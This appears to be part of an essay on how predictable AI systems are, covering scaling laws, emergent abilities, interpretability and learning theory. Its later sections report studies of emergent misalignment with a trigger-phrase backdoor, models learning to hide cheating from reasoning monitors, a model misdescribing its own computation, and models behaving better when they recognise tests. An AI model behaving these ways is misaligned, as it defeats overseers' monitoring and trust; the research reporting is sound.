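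| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 are more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning in writing before answering lets a model do much more without lowering its loss.

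Developers could try to extrapolate the scores directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, continued along a straight line. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. A forecast based on any one of these measures would have been wrong about at least one of the others.

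Test results can also overstate what a model can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's systems kept improving between June and October 2026, but the length of task they could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes this to tests favouring tasks that a machine can mark automatically, while real work is messier. Loosemore had this gap in mind when he accused researchers of testing their systems in sheltered conditions.

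### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If such jumps were common, testing small systems would give little warning of what larger ones could do.

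Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will get about one answer in a thousand right. At 70 per cent per digit it gets about 3 per cent of answers right, at 90 per cent about 35, and at 99 per cent about 90. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

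Their argument explains many of the jumps, but Lourie, Hu and Cho note that some remain whatever the score. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starts and found that on some tasks, some runs learned the skill and the rest did not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A developer who trains one model of each size therefore sees a jump at a size that depends partly on luck, and a smoother scoring method would not remove it. Someone who trained many small models could have seen the rare successes and known that larger models would learn the skill.

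The scoring argument also does not mean that all-or-nothing scores are wrong. A robot that gets nine digits of a ten-digit door code right still can't open the door. The jump matters to people who care about complete success, and they have to measure the underlying skill early enough to predict the jump.

OpenAI's own account suggests that developers still often don't know in advance what a model will be able to do. The company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve important ones. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, but Pachocki does not know what they will be and says the company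 may not be testing for them.

Complexity researchers would require more than surprise to call an ability emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserve the word for new higher-level properties that can be described with fewer variables and a simpler theory than the underlying mechanism requires. To show that a jump in a score meets this standard, somebody has to find the simpler description, as physicists did when they replaced the motions of molecules with temperature and pressure. Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent abilities from intelligence, which they associate with solving problems using less and less time and resources. A model could gain many new skills by growing larger and still fall short of intelligence in this sense, because it would be using more resources to do more.

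### Emergent misalignment

Wilson and Yudkowsky wanted to predict a system's abilities, but they cared more about predicting its goals. A 2025 experiment showed how badly intuition can fail at predicting goals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI.

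They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some answers praised tyrants or recommended that AI enslave people. The original GPT-4o never answered this way. On a broader set of questions written before the main experiments, the rate was about 6 per cent. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports a rate of about 50 per cent on the selected questions for the newer GPT-4.1.

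In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, and the same code produced almost no hostility. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the change, which apparently depended on the assistant deceiving someone. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That model gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

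Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence than the usual claim that nobody predicted a result, because people tend to find a result obvious once they know it.

The discovery also shows how much a few inexpensive experiments can reveal. Betley and colleagues found the effect in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and others soon reproduced it in models with fewer than a billion weights. Goertzel hoped people would learn about machine ethics this way. But Betley and colleagues came across the effect while studying something else, and nobody knows how many similar effects remain undiscovered because no one has tried the right experiment.

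### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is cheating to get a good score. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training for writing down its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing them down.

For example, suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut loses 2 points. Taking a shortcut and mentioning it then scores −1, the worst of the three options. Taking one silently still scores 1, which is more than honest work.

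This failure is easier to foresee than emergent misalignment. People can expect it without understanding the network's weights, just by comparing what the scoring rule rewards with what the developers want.

Models' written reasoning may become less useful even without such penalties. METR's *Notes* (2026) describe an experiment in which a little extra training taught four models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. On a different set of tasks, they then followed such instructions 8.8 per cent of the time, up from 2.9 per cent. Kaplan adds that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

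### Explanations after training

Even if nobody can derive a network's behaviour in advance, people may be able to work out afterwards how the network produces it. Interpretability researchers try to do this by studying the weights and the signals between units. Their clearest successes involve small networks.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers that wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After much more training, it quickly began to get nearly all the others right.

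By examining the weights, they found that the network turned each number into an angle, much like a position on the clock, and used trigonometry to combine the angles. For a sum *a* + *b* and a possible answer *c*, it calculated a score close to

$$\sum_{k}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big)$$

for a few whole numbers *k*. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer, and for wrong answers they mostly cancel. The researchers could also measure how far this method had developed at each point in training. It grew gradually for a long time before the score on new sums jumped, so the suddenness was real in the score but not in the mechanism.

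This meets the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, since a short formula replaces thousands of weights. It also answers one part of Loosemore's concept-builder story. The network's weights look like noise, but they perform a simple computation, and removing the parts that do not belong to that computation improves the answers. But researchers could recognise the trigonometry because they already knew the mathematical structure of addition, and nobody has a similar theory of tact or honesty to look for.

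Explanations of large models have been less complete. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, and nobody could have known from the answer that this explanation was false. The researchers estimated in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

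Interpretability research has also partly explained emergent misalignment. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after training on bad advice or insecure code. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give hostile answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the misalignment.

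So the extra training seems to have strengthened a character that the model had already learned from text. This explains the result of the security-class control, because a teacher who writes flawed code on request is not being malicious. The explanation is also useful because it gives developers something to monitor, but researchers found it only after Betley and colleagues had found the problem.

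### Theories of learning

Theorists have tried to explain why training works. Older theory suggested that a network with more weights than training examples would simply memorise the examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned every label. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also did well on new pictures. A theory based only on how much a network could memorise therefore can't explain why it generalises.

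One successful line of theory studies networks whose layers are infinitely wide. In one version, mathematicians can solve the training process exactly, but the network's internal features hardly change, so it does not form concepts in any interesting sense. The rules that Yang and colleagues used for transferring settings come from another version, in which the features do change and the training process is much harder to solve. The mathematics therefore becomes difficult when the network learns concepts, which is where Loosemore expected the complexity to be.

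Hutter, who devised AIXI, offered a simple explanation of scaling laws in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). Imagine that the delivery robot learns which door belongs to which recipient by memorising each one the first time it visits. Some recipients order often and many order rarely. If the *i*th most frequent customer receives a share of the parcels proportional to 1/*i*², the chance that the next parcel is for someone new is about

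$$\frac{0.69}{\sqrt n}$$

after *n* deliveries. The robot gets about 7 per cent of deliveries wrong after 100 parcels, 3.5 per cent after 400, and 1.7 per cent after 1,600. Its error follows a power law, as in a scaling law.

The example also shows how smooth and sudden progress can coexist. For each recipient, the robot goes from always wrong to always right in a single visit, but its overall error falls steadily because there are so many recipients. Similarly, a language model's loss could fall smoothly while individual abilities appeared suddenly. Someone who knew only the robot's overall error could forecast that error well but not which recipient the robot would learn next.

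In this model the exponent depends on how the customers' orders are distributed. If orders were spread more evenly, the error would fall more slowly. A designer therefore could not work out the learning curve from the robot's program alone and would also have to measure the distribution of orders in the town. A real network does much more than memorise, so Hutter's model explains how a scaling law could arise but not what a particular network has learned.

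Progress since then has been uneven. In 2026 Lourie and colleagues tried many simple mathematical models of how the best training settings change with size, and none worked consistently. A model that ignored size was hard to beat. They could forecast the loss and describe the broad trend in sensitivity, but not the finer details.

### Two readings of the record

Someone on Loosemore's side would say that AI's largest success came from building complete networks and measuring them. Developers tried thousands of variants, kept what worked and found the regularities afterwards. Even a trade report, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, now treats it as normal that developers learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Loosemore's advice to experiment has held up much better than the hope of proving a design correct before building it.

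His other advice has held up less well. He thought it safest to stay close to the human cognitive system, but today's networks resemble it only loosely. He also expected a search far from the human design to be hopeless without extraordinary luck. Gradient descent succeeded because small changes to a large network usually bring small improvements, which he had ruled out in his concept-builder story.

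Yudkowsky can claim some support from the same record. He wanted an exact measure of performance that did not depend on a machine's mechanism, like lift for an aeroplane, and the loss is such a measure. It also comes from probability theory. A model whose total loss on a text is *S* assigns that text a probability of e^−S, the quantity that Bayes' rule uses to compare hypotheses. Developers have relied on the loss for years to decide which network to build next.

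Researchers can predict a good deal about large trained networks, but they have not been able to predict what a model will aim at. The main lesson for Yudkowsky and Soares is that people have learned to make these systems more capable much faster than they have learned to understand them. Emergent misalignment supports this view, since a small change in training altered a model's apparent values in a way experts did not expect. Interpretability research also supports it, because it has mostly explained behaviour that somebody had already observed.

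Supporters of experiment can cite some evidence that behaviour improves with model size. IT之家 reports figures from Kaplan in which an automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. If the trend were reliable, developers could extrapolate it as they do the loss. But Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at recognising tests, so part of the fall may come from models behaving better only when tested. Scaling laws for loss do not have this problem, because a model can lower its loss on unseen text only by predicting the text better.

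OpenAI's forecast of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 lets both sides make predictions that could turn out wrong. Before the next models reach that range, researchers could publish a list of the abilities and faults they expect, with probabilities, then compare it with what testers find. If the list were mostly right, people would have learned to predict more than the loss without first deriving a network's behaviour from its rules.
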